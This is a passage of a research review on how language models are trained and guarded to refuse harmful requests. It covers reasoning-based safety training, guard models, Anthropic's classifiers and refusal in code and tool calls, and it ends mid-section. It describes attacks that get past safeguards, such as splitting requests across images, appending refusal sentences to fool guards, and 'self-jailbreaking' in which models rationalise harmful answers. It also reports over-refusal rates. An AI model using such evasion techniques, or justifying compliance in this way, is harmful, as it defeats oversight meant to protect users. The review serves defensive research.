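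These results are dated, since OpenAI has replaced o1, and even at the time they included some failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that o1 scored only about 95% on the benchmark OpenAI displayed, which tested ordinary chat refusals. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people had designed the test attacks against models without this training, and he expects new attacks aimed at the reasoning. OpenAI's system card for o1 likewise claimed the best results on "known jailbreaks", which is weak evidence of how the model would handle unknown ones.

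Mowshowitz also reports that o1 did somewhat better when it had more computing time to think. This modestly supports the idea that safety can grow with capability, though better reasoning makes a model safer only if the model uses it to apply the rules. In its full paper, OpenAI calls o1's progress a reason for optimism but warns that the trend may not last, because a more capable model might develop goals its developers did not intend.

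### Do models already know which requests are harmful?

Reasoning won't help a model that has never learned what makes a request harmful. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) therefore asked, in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, whether models fail on unfamiliar prompts because they lack this knowledge or because they don't use it.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, using a small dataset (800 harmful and 2,500 helpful examples) and a large one (5,000 and 30,000). They then tested it on plainly harmful requests and on four kinds of altered prompt unlike the training data. In the usual test, which takes the model's most likely answer, even the small dataset protected the model well against plain requests but poorly against altered ones.

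Wang and colleagues next sampled between 4 and 128 answers to each prompt and counted an attack as a failure if the guard model Llama Guard 3 judged at least one answer safe. With 128 answers, the attack success rate on altered prompts fell by an average of 60%, and for two of the four kinds of alteration, it dropped below 10%. They conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge but that training it to refuse doesn't reliably bring that knowledge out.

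This is weaker evidence than it first appears. If each answer is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that all $N$ are harmful is

$$(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $N = 128$, that is about 7.5%. A model that gave harmful answers 98% of the time would therefore have an attack success rate below 10% on this test. Some of the safe answers could also be irrelevant or garbled, because a guard model only checks for harm.

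In a similar test with a stricter threshold, Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful prompt from models that had already learned to reason about safety. Many prompts that got a harmful answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. Models that usually respond safely to a prompt evidently have some relevant knowledge, but a user who can ask repeatedly will still get an occasional harmful answer. At a 10% failure rate, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

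### Why bare refusals teach shortcuts

Wang and colleagues blame the simplicity of the target. A typical refusal is a stock apology, and a model can learn when to produce it from superficial features of the prompt. They describe the consequence with an informal bound from the study of how models transfer to new data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

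Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ are the failure rates on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two groups internally, and $\lambda$ is the error that the model's limits make unavoidable. Suppose $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is 2% and $\lambda$ is 3%. If $d$ is 0.05, the failure rate on unfamiliar prompts is at most 10%, but if $d$ is 0.6, it could be as high as 65%. Training on more examples of the same kind lowers $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, but that doesn't help much if $d$ is large.

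They plotted the model's hidden states at layer 22 to examine $d$. Plain harmful requests were well separated from helpful ones, while the altered requests were mixed in with the helpful ones. In two models whose safety training had acted directly on the hidden states, both kinds of harmful request were separate from the helpful ones. Other researchers found a similar overlap between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. The pattern is consistent with the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, because a plot in a few dimensions leaves out most of what the hidden states contain.

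### Training on guided reasoning

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* proposes replacing bare refusals with reasoning that leads to a refusal. A language model receives each harmful request along with guidelines for breaking the problem into steps and considering matters such as the user's intent, the context, social values and cultural sensitivity. The model may analyse the request openly in its reasoning, but its final answer must be a refusal.

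The guidelines also make the model stop regularly to assess its progress and give each step a safety score between 0 and 1. In early experiments, the model produced sensible reflections and scores but sometimes still failed to refuse. In terms of the earlier calculation, $j$ was high and $f$ was too low. Wang and colleagues therefore required the model to end its reasoning with a refusal that takes the scores into account.

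They keep only the examples whose reasoning follows the guidelines and whose answer refuses, then remove the guidelines and fine-tune the model on what is left. As in deliberative alignment, the model has to learn the guidelines because it won't be given them when it is used. Unlike OpenAI's rules, which describe what the company allows, these guidelines mostly describe how to think about a request.

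Wang and colleagues report that the method significantly improved safety on unfamiliar attacks, and that both the reflection and the required final refusal contributed. But the four attacks they tested changed the wording or framing of a request, so the improvement doesn't show that the method works for tables, speech or images.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment still trained models to decide whether to comply or refuse, and that decision could depend on how a request was worded. Yuan and colleagues print extracts of o3's reasoning about two requests for the same technical information. When the wording hinted at a bad purpose, o3 cited the policy and concluded that it must refuse. When the purpose was unclear, the extract shows o3 immediately planning its answer, without mentioning the rules. A model trained on the rules can still leave them out of its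 reasoning if nothing in the prompt suggests that they apply.

Safe-completion training, the successor that OpenAI used for GPT-5, changes both stages. The supervised examples include general guidance as a third option besides answering and refusing. Reinforcement learning uses the reward described earlier, safety multiplied by helpfulness. Suppose a full answer to a borderline request scores 0.2 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, general guidance scores 1 and 0.6, and a bare refusal scores 1 and 0.1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the guidance.

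OpenAI also rewrote its rules on wrongdoing to match. They used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for something illegal, and now depend on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded four answers to each.

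In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on *dual-use* prompts, whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. Safety on other prompts stayed about the same, with one small decline on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that rise comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

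People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without knowing which model wrote each answer or what OpenAI's rules were. In the table, the result for the model with refusal training is to the left of each arrow.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Answers judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% → 90% | 30% → 53% |
| o3 → GPT-5 Thinking | 85% → 90% | 32% → 56% |

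The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. An attack success rate would not show this improvement, because it counts every unsafe answer equally.

For unusual formats, judging the answer has an advantage over judging the request, because dangerous instructions have to appear in the answer before they can do harm, however the user disguises the request. This addresses the generation safety problem of Maskey and colleagues, where the user asks only for a translation or conversion. But the answer can also be in code or cipher, so the reward model must be able to interpret the format too. Yuan and colleagues used prompts from everyday use and broke down their results by purpose and type of harm, not by format.

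### When the reasoning doesn't protect the answer

Some evidence suggests that $j$ and $f$ do vary with the form of a request. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models' refusals depended heavily on the chat template and on sensitive words, so a chain of thought doesn't by itself remove shortcuts. GPT-5 did badly on the multiple-choice questions that other models wrote in Chinese, despite its newer safety training.

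Language can affect the model's reasoning as well as the request. *ACTR* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes models that produce safety-oriented thoughts and then give an inconsistent answer. It attributes part of the problem to training that rewards complete responses. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* argues that models learn to reason in the language of the prompt. If the safety examples contain only English reasoning, a model that gets a question in Thai has to reason about the rules in Thai, which it never practised. The essay proposes translating the reasoning as well as the prompts, but presents its explanation only as an interpretation of its results.

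The case for reasoning assumes that the model restates every request in familiar terms. A model that reasons in Thai about a Thai request skips that step. Training it to reason in English might restore the step, but users would then need to read English to check the reasoning.

Reasoning can also lead a model away from its rules. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after harmless training in mathematics or programming, reasoning models used their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests, for example by assuming without evidence that the user had an innocent purpose. The ability that helps a model recognize harm in an encoded request can therefore also help it justify ignoring that harm. Better reasoning may not automatically make a model safer, and developers who improve a model's reasoning may have to repeat its safety training.

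Visible safety reasoning can also leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides, as Wang, Tang and colleagues point out in *More Thinking, Less Talking*. A model that decodes dangerous instructions in its chain of thought has already written them down, even if it then refuses to repeat them. Developers can hide the reasoning from users, but then users can't check why the model refused, and developers can't hide it in an open-weight model that people run themselves.

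Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that the method can only be as good as the rules. He thinks it helps a well-behaved model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but that following a flawed framework more exactly would only make matters worse. Rules written for chat may not cover whether to translate a threat for a moderator or run a database command that deletes records, so a model can understand such a request perfectly and still have no rule that settles it.

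### Habits that survive from the original model

OpenAI generated the reasoning with the same kind of model that it then trained. Developers of smaller models often copy the reasoning of a stronger model instead, and Pathmanathan and Huang studied how much of the stronger model's safety transfers to the smaller one. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six ordinary models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as students. The teachers generated reasoning about prompts from a dataset of 41,000, and Pathmanathan and Huang filtered the reasoning with Llama Guard 3 and trained the students on the rest.

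Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't always produce safer students. Weak teachers also damaged the students' other abilities. Even the strongest student, Qwen2.5-14B, lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

Students that reasoned in the new way still gave some unsafe answers, and Pathmanathan and Huang trace these to the student's original model. For each answer, they compared the hidden state of the trained student at the last token, $h_{\text{new}}$, with that of the student before training, $h_{\text{old}}$:

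$$\text{similarity} = \frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}} \rVert\, \lVert h_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, as though training had changed the model less in those cases. The remedy is to generate eight answers and return the one with the lowest similarity. For example, if the old state is $(3, 1)$ for two answers and the new states are $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, the similarities are 0.96 and 0.60, so the user gets the second answer.

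The table gives average changes relative to a single answer, before any reinforcement learning. A 28.2% reduction would lower an attack success rate of 40% to about 29%. A negative reduction means attacks succeeded more often.

| How the answer is chosen | Attack reduction: DAN | Attack reduction: WildJailbreak | Attack reduction: StrongREJECT | Accuracy lost: maths | Accuracy lost: general knowledge |
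|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% | 5.8% |
| Lowest similarity, layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Lowest similarity, best layer | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.3% | −7.8% | −17.6% |

The layer 12 figures are a fairer guide than the last row, which uses the best layer for each model and test. After reinforcement learning, the same method still reduced successful attacks by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so the training had not removed the earlier unsafe behavior. Choosing the answer with the highest model confidence made the results much worse, which suggests that the student models were often confident in unsafe answers.

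Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of utility minimal, but losing 11.4% of accuracy on general knowledge is substantial, and the method also requires generating eight answers. The link to the original model is also only a correlation. The training taught the students to write safety reasoning, so answers that contain a lot of it would differ more from the original model's in any case. The remedy may partly select for a cautious style, which could increase over-refusal, and the mathematics and knowledge tests don't measure over-refusal.

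One check supports their explanation. When they applied the same selection to models with ordinary instruction training, attacks fell by at most 2.3% at layer 12. The leftover habits may be a by-product of copying another model's reasoning, in which case they are weaker evidence about deliberative alignment as OpenAI practises it. In a related experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models to copy o1-mini's refusals and found that this made the models less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

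Reasoning copied from a teacher model can still protect the student. Pathmanathan and Huang also tested their models against an attacking model that revised its attempts over several turns. The attacks succeeded on 68% of requests against the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and on 18% after it was trained on safety reasoning. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%. The larger model improved far more, which would be expected if safety reasoning depends on general ability, but the two students also came from different model families and had different teachers. Choosing among eight answers barely helped in this test, with rates of 18% and 66%.

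## The case for a separate checker

All the approaches so far change the model that answers the user. A developer can instead leave that model unchanged and add a checker that reads the conversation and blocks or replaces a harmful reply. The checker is often a guard model, but it can also be a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, or a second call to the main model with different instructions.

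Developers can update a checker without retraining the main model. A checker can also read both the request and the reply, so it can catch harm that appears only in the reply. For unusual formats, its most useful feature may be converting the input into a familiar form before it is judged.

### Turning pictures into words

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced an early system of this kind, ECSO, in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They gave five vision-language models 1,110 harmful written requests, each with a harmless picture that the model didn't need. All five models responded harmlessly almost every time without the pictures, but four of them did so only about 20% of the time with the pictures.

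ECSO works in four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the picture in words, with the user's question in view so that it includes the relevant details.
4. The model answers again from the description alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

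On pictures that contained written requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers rose to 90.3%. The paper gives the starting figure as 31.7%, but its results for the eight kinds of harm average 48.1%. The models wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of their answers to ordinary questions, and a false alarm does little harm because the model still answers from the description. Removing the picture adds to the benefit of the second attempt. When Gou and colleagues left it in for the last step, the harmless rate on the first set of requests was 85.6%, compared with 91.8% without it.

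Like text-guided alignment, ECSO can only draw on refusals that the language model already makes in plain text.

### The Structure Rewriting Guardrail

Broomfield and colleagues extended the idea from pictures to any input that a model can rewrite as plain English. They chose plain English after comparing matched versions of 500 harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the same request came as text, inside one image, or split across several images.

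| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Text was the safest format, or within a percentage point of the safest, for every model except GPT-4o mini. Across all the image variants tested, attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with one image and 28.4% with several. Developers have since replaced all of these 2024 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

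The guardrail uses a rewriter $C$ and the main model $B$:

1. $C$ turns the prompt $P$, including any images, into a plain English instruction $C(P)$ with the same meaning, without answering it.
2. $B$ responds to $C(P)$.
3. A detector checks whether that response is a refusal. If it is, the user gets the refusal and the process stops.
4. Otherwise, $B$ answers the original prompt $P$.

ECSO answers from its description of the picture. This guardrail uses the rewritten version only as a test, so a harmless question about a photograph still gets an answer based on the photograph.

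Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, which served as both rewriter and main model, using the two image formats that had worked best against it. The guardrail cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia system in which one language model moderates another's conversations, cut the attack success rate to 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests.

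The guardrail works well partly because a harmful answer requires two failures. The rewriting check alone let 14% of harmful requests through, and GPT-4o alone answered 44%. If the two failures were unrelated, both would occur in $0.14 \times 0.44 \approx 6\%$ of cases, which matches the result. However, a harmless request is refused if either the check or GPT-4o refuses it. The check wrongly blocked 6% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 13%, so if these errors were also unrelated, together they would refuse $1 - 0.94 \times 0.87 \approx 18\%$.

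The test used only 90 harmless requests in each format, so a four-point rise in false alarms is about seven requests. The guardrail also takes up to three calls to a large model for each prompt. It doesn't check the final answer, so if a harmful request passes the first check and the model answers the original, nothing else stops the reply.

### Checking the picture itself

A description can leave out the detail that makes a picture dangerous. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) therefore keeps the picture and uses two outside evaluators. One uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same numerical form, to measure how closely the picture matches a list of unsafe subjects. The other, a reward model, scores the text of the reply. If both detect a problem, ETA restarts the reply with a cautious opening phrase, generates several candidates for each sentence and keeps the best.

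Requiring both evaluators to flag a case reduces false alarms but misses more harm. If each one catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated, together they would wrongly flag 1% of harmless cases and catch 81% of harmful ones. The rule also misses harmful written requests with innocent pictures, like the ones that Gou and colleagues used, because the picture evaluator would not flag the picture.

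Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, found that CLIP's score for a whole picture often fails to separate safe pictures from unsafe ones when the scene is complicated. A weapon in one corner may hardly affect the overall score. GuardAlign divides the picture into patches and compares each patch with several descriptions of each unsafe subject. It does this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. Here the cost of matching patch $m$ to description $n$ is

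$$C(m,n) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{x}^m, \mathbf{z}^n)$$

where $\mathbf{x}^m$ and $\mathbf{z}^n$ are CLIP's representations of the two. GuardAlign blanks out the patches that match unsafe descriptions too cheaply. It then adds a cautious opening phrase and makes the model pay more attention to it, because its effect otherwise fades and some replies begin with a refusal but go on to comply.

The table gives the share of unsafe responses on the SPA-VL test of harmful image-and-text requests.

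| Model | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% | 23.4% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.9% | 13.6% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 7.2% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

In the main comparison, GuardAlign had the lowest rate for all seven models on all five tests. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the SPA-VL test took 37 minutes without a defence, 42 with GuardAlign and two and a half hours with ETA. GuardAlign also slightly raised accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

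But GuardAlign only handles pictures. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that audio and video would each need their own detector, and that they haven't tried the method on reasoning models. A developer who builds a specialised checker for each modality has to keep up with the same growing list of formats as one who adds every format to the training data.

### One guard for four modalities

A guard model that learns general signs of harm could avoid that list. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one guard for text, images, video and audio. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts all four, and used more than 210,000 labelled examples. Larger models wrote an explanation for each label, and the guard learned to give a verdict, the kind of harm and an explanation.

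They measured performance mainly with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged items that are harmful and $R$ is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Accuracy alone can mislead. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, labelled every picture safe when it saw pictures alone. Its accuracy was still 64.2%, because most of the pictures were safe, but its F1 score was zero.

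Zhu and colleagues trained versions of the guard on three modalities and tested them on the fourth to see whether the guard could judge a modality absent from its safety training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Modality tested | In the safety training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out lowered scores by at most 3.4 points. The paper's averages of 81.8 and 79.4 omit audio. The averages across all four modalities are 77.5 and 75.8. The text score is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the fully trained larger guard averaged only 77.2 on text, but this doesn't affect the other rows.

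The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 56.3 on the image tests before any guard training. Guard training on examples in other modalities, with no labelled pictures, therefore added about 20 points. This adds to the evidence from SEA-Guard that learning to label harm carries over to new modalities more easily than learning to refuse harmful requests.

The modalities weren't entirely new to the guard, though. Video consists of pictures, and one of the two audio tests was a text test read aloud by speech software. Qwen2.5-Omni could also understand all four modalities from the start, an advantage that a guard lacks if it can't read a format.

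Adding explanations to the training labels raised the guard's F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points in each modality. On video with text and audio with text, training on labels alone made the guard less accurate than the original model, while training with explanations made it more accurate. However, writing an explanation for every verdict makes the guard slower.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for checkers built for commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which used one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training examples from written rules about what is allowed, so it can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples. Anthropic reports that the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased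 computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that reading requests and replies separately was a weakness, because a disguised reply can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request. Disguise also hurts the attacker by making the model less accurate. One form cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. But the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

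They first replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each reply alongside its request. Then they put a cheaper classifier in front, so that the expensive one only had to read suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which estimates the probability of harm from the main model's activations:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores before that conversion:

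$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, so a confident probe can outweigh a doubtful classifier.

A probe could be especially useful for unfamiliar formats because it uses the main model's internal representation of the input and doesn't have to decode the input itself. But the model must represent harm in a way the probe can recognise, which the models in the refusal-direction research did less reliably outside English.

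People tried to get the protected models to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
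| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and clear. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The robustness ranking is less certain. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the separate classifiers. Still, in more than 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system.

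Anthropic describes the final system's 0.050% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the original system's 0.38%. The version of separate classifiers in the table refused 0.073% of exchanges, and two of the later systems refused less than the final one. All these rates are low. The final system refused about one in 2,000 exchanges.

The results may not hold for wider use, because the classifiers tested covered only four kinds of weapons. The main results also don't include separate figures for images, speech or different languages.

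### False alarms and gaps in coverage

False alarms can become a serious problem when a developer wants more certainty, as with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic set a wider safety margin than for earlier models, so that its classifiers would also block some harmless requests close to the dangerous ones. In biology, Anthropic expected many false alarms, which would send legitimate users to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

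Anthropic could then adjust the classifiers after release. In the company's own tests, an August 2026 update reduced these switches to a weaker model by 85% for biology questions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). With a separate checker, a developer can correct the classifier's mistakes without changing how the main model answers.

A checker protects only the conversations that pass through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the checker out. Safety training stays with the model, although further training can weaken it.

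### Guards that take refusal wording as proof of safety

A checker can also learn shortcuts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a common training set for guard models. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A guard model can therefore do well in training by treating the wording of a refusal as proof of safety, without checking what else the response contains.

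Researchers tested nine guard models by adding a refusal sentence to harmful responses and leaving everything else unchanged. For each guard, the table shows how many of 282 harmful responses it caught at first but labelled harmless after the addition of at least one of three refusal sentences. The last column gives the same count for three unrelated or neutral sentences.

| Guard model | Refusal sentence | Neutral sentence |
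|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Refusal wording alone barely affected the two Nemotron guards. Their training data included a wider range of safe responses, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help, so refusals were not the only sign of safety. The cause and the likely remedy are much the same as for models that learn to refuse every multiple-choice question.

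The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. Both ETA and GuardAlign address replies that begin with a refusal and then give harmful content. The Structure Rewriting Guardrail could let such replies through, because it returns the reply to the rewritten request whenever its detector finds a refusal. Broomfield and colleagues used a language model to grade the whole reply, which should reduce the risk, but they also suggest keyword search as an option.

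Feng and colleagues partly fixed this by switching off the parts of each guard most responsible for the shortcut, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered. The average failure rate on this test fell from 16.4% to 3.4% across seven guards, with little change in ordinary performance. The GuardReasoner models still failed on 11.7% and 8.5% of harmful responses.

### The price of an equally capable checker

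In the three families where Feng and colleagues could compare two sizes of guard, the smaller guard's failure rate was 6 to 7.5 points higher on average. This supports the argument for safety-capability parity, that a filter weaker than the model it protects may miss content that the model can interpret. To avoid this, Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model.

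The main model can check a conversation with little extra computing, and less than any other checker of equal ability would need, because it has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. These assessments should improve as the model does.

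On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review, but if Anthropic used self-assessment to block replies, the rate would be 20 times the refusal rate of its probe-and-classifier system. The assessment also comes after the response, so it can reveal misuse but doesn't by itself prevent the first harmful answer.

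O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that persuades the model to cooperate may also distort its judgement afterwards. ECSO gives some evidence that judging is easier than answering safely. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 of its own responses, half of them unsafe. But the requests behind those responses weren't designed to fool the judge as well, so the objection still applies to determined attackers. O'Shei recommends keeping separate controls alongside self-assessment.

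A second copy of the main model could read each exchange without having taken part in it, but running it on everything might nearly double the computation. A first stage that selects which exchanges to check can reduce this. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, so if checking an exchange took as much computation as answering it, using a copy of the main model as the second stage would add about 5.5%.

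The saving depends on the first stage recognising which exchanges need a closer look. If it sends 95% of harmful exchanges to the second stage, which catches 98% of those, the system catches about 93%. If it sends only 60% of harmful exchanges in an unfamiliar format, the system catches at most 60% of them, however capable the second model is.

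## Whether refusals in text carry over to code, structured data and tool calls

How much any of these remedies needs to do depends on what models learn when they learn to refuse. If a model refuses a request because it understands the harm, it should also refuse when the request is written as a program or a table, or requires a tool, provided the model can read the format. If it refuses because the request resembles harmful ones in its training, it should refuse less often as requests look less like ordinary prose.

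The two explanations predict the same behaviour for plain English requests, because harmful meaning and familiar wording go together. Small changes of wording begin to separate them. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that small open models refused less often when the one word in a harmful request that most provoked refusal was replaced, but their responses became only slightly more harmful. Some of their refusals therefore depended on wording, though the effects were modest.

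Larger changes of wording have a similarly mixed effect. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the average refusal rate across five models stayed between 75% and 82% for all five forms of the harmful requests. Only six of 20 comparisons between a plain and an altered form showed a statistically significant difference in unsafe answers, and most of those differences were decreases. Models also refused between 6% and 18% of harmless requests in at least one altered form after answering the plain one. These results would fit a model that judges meaning fairly well but gets borderline cases wrong in both directions. However, all five forms were ordinary language, with no code, tables or markup.

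### Code and data formats

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *CodeAttack* that models' refusals weakened as inputs moved further from ordinary language, and were weaker in less common programming languages. They therefore called for safety algorithms that match models' coding ability. Yoosuf and colleagues later found similar weaknesses with data formats such as YAML and XML, even in the best-defended model they tested. Both results favour the familiar-wording explanation, but developers have since replaced the models tested.

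Newer evidence on code mostly concerns what the user asks for, not how the request is written. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites an unpublished benchmark in which 13 models specialised for programming refused nearly all harmful requests for an explanation. The models refused matched requests for a working program less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

Being more lenient with a program than with an explanation isn't strictly a failure of link safety, because the two aren't equivalent. But Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, argue that models should be stricter about programs, because a harmful program works as written, while a person still has to act on an explanation. A model that judged by harm alone would not be more lenient with the program. The cause could be competing objectives, if training in programming rewards finished code strongly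 enough to outweigh safety.

Older benchmarks can't show how large the difference is, because many of them mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for code. It would refuse 72.5% of an even mixture, but only about 50% of a collection in which 99% of the requests are for code. Young and Moody had five language models sort 6,675 prompts from eight collections, which gave 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge. In four of the collections, more than 99% of the prompts were for code. At least four of the five models agreed on 95% of the prompts, so the distinction seems clear enough to use. Young and Moody did not test how models respond to the prompts.

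Brief searches of research preprints in December 2026 found no study that gave current models matched harmful requests in prose, tables and spreadsheets. Developers may report such tests in the documents they publish with new models, but the searches did not cover those documents.

### Refusing in words while making the call

Researchers have studied tool calls much more closely. Tool calls are themselves structured data, which the model writes in a fixed notation.

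Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refrain from carrying them out through tool calls. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 in six domains (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure). Each domain had four or five simulated tools that returned invented personal data. Each also had seven harmful scenarios, of which two were plain requests and five used known jailbreak techniques.

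They also varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. A neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. A safety version also told it to check whether an action was authorised and to explain itself if it could not comply. A third version encouraged it to call tools first and often. With repetitions and other variations, this produced 13,533 harmful interactions and 3,887 legitimate ones.

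Fixed rules, not another language model, determined which calls were forbidden. Every harmful interaction had one of four outcomes:

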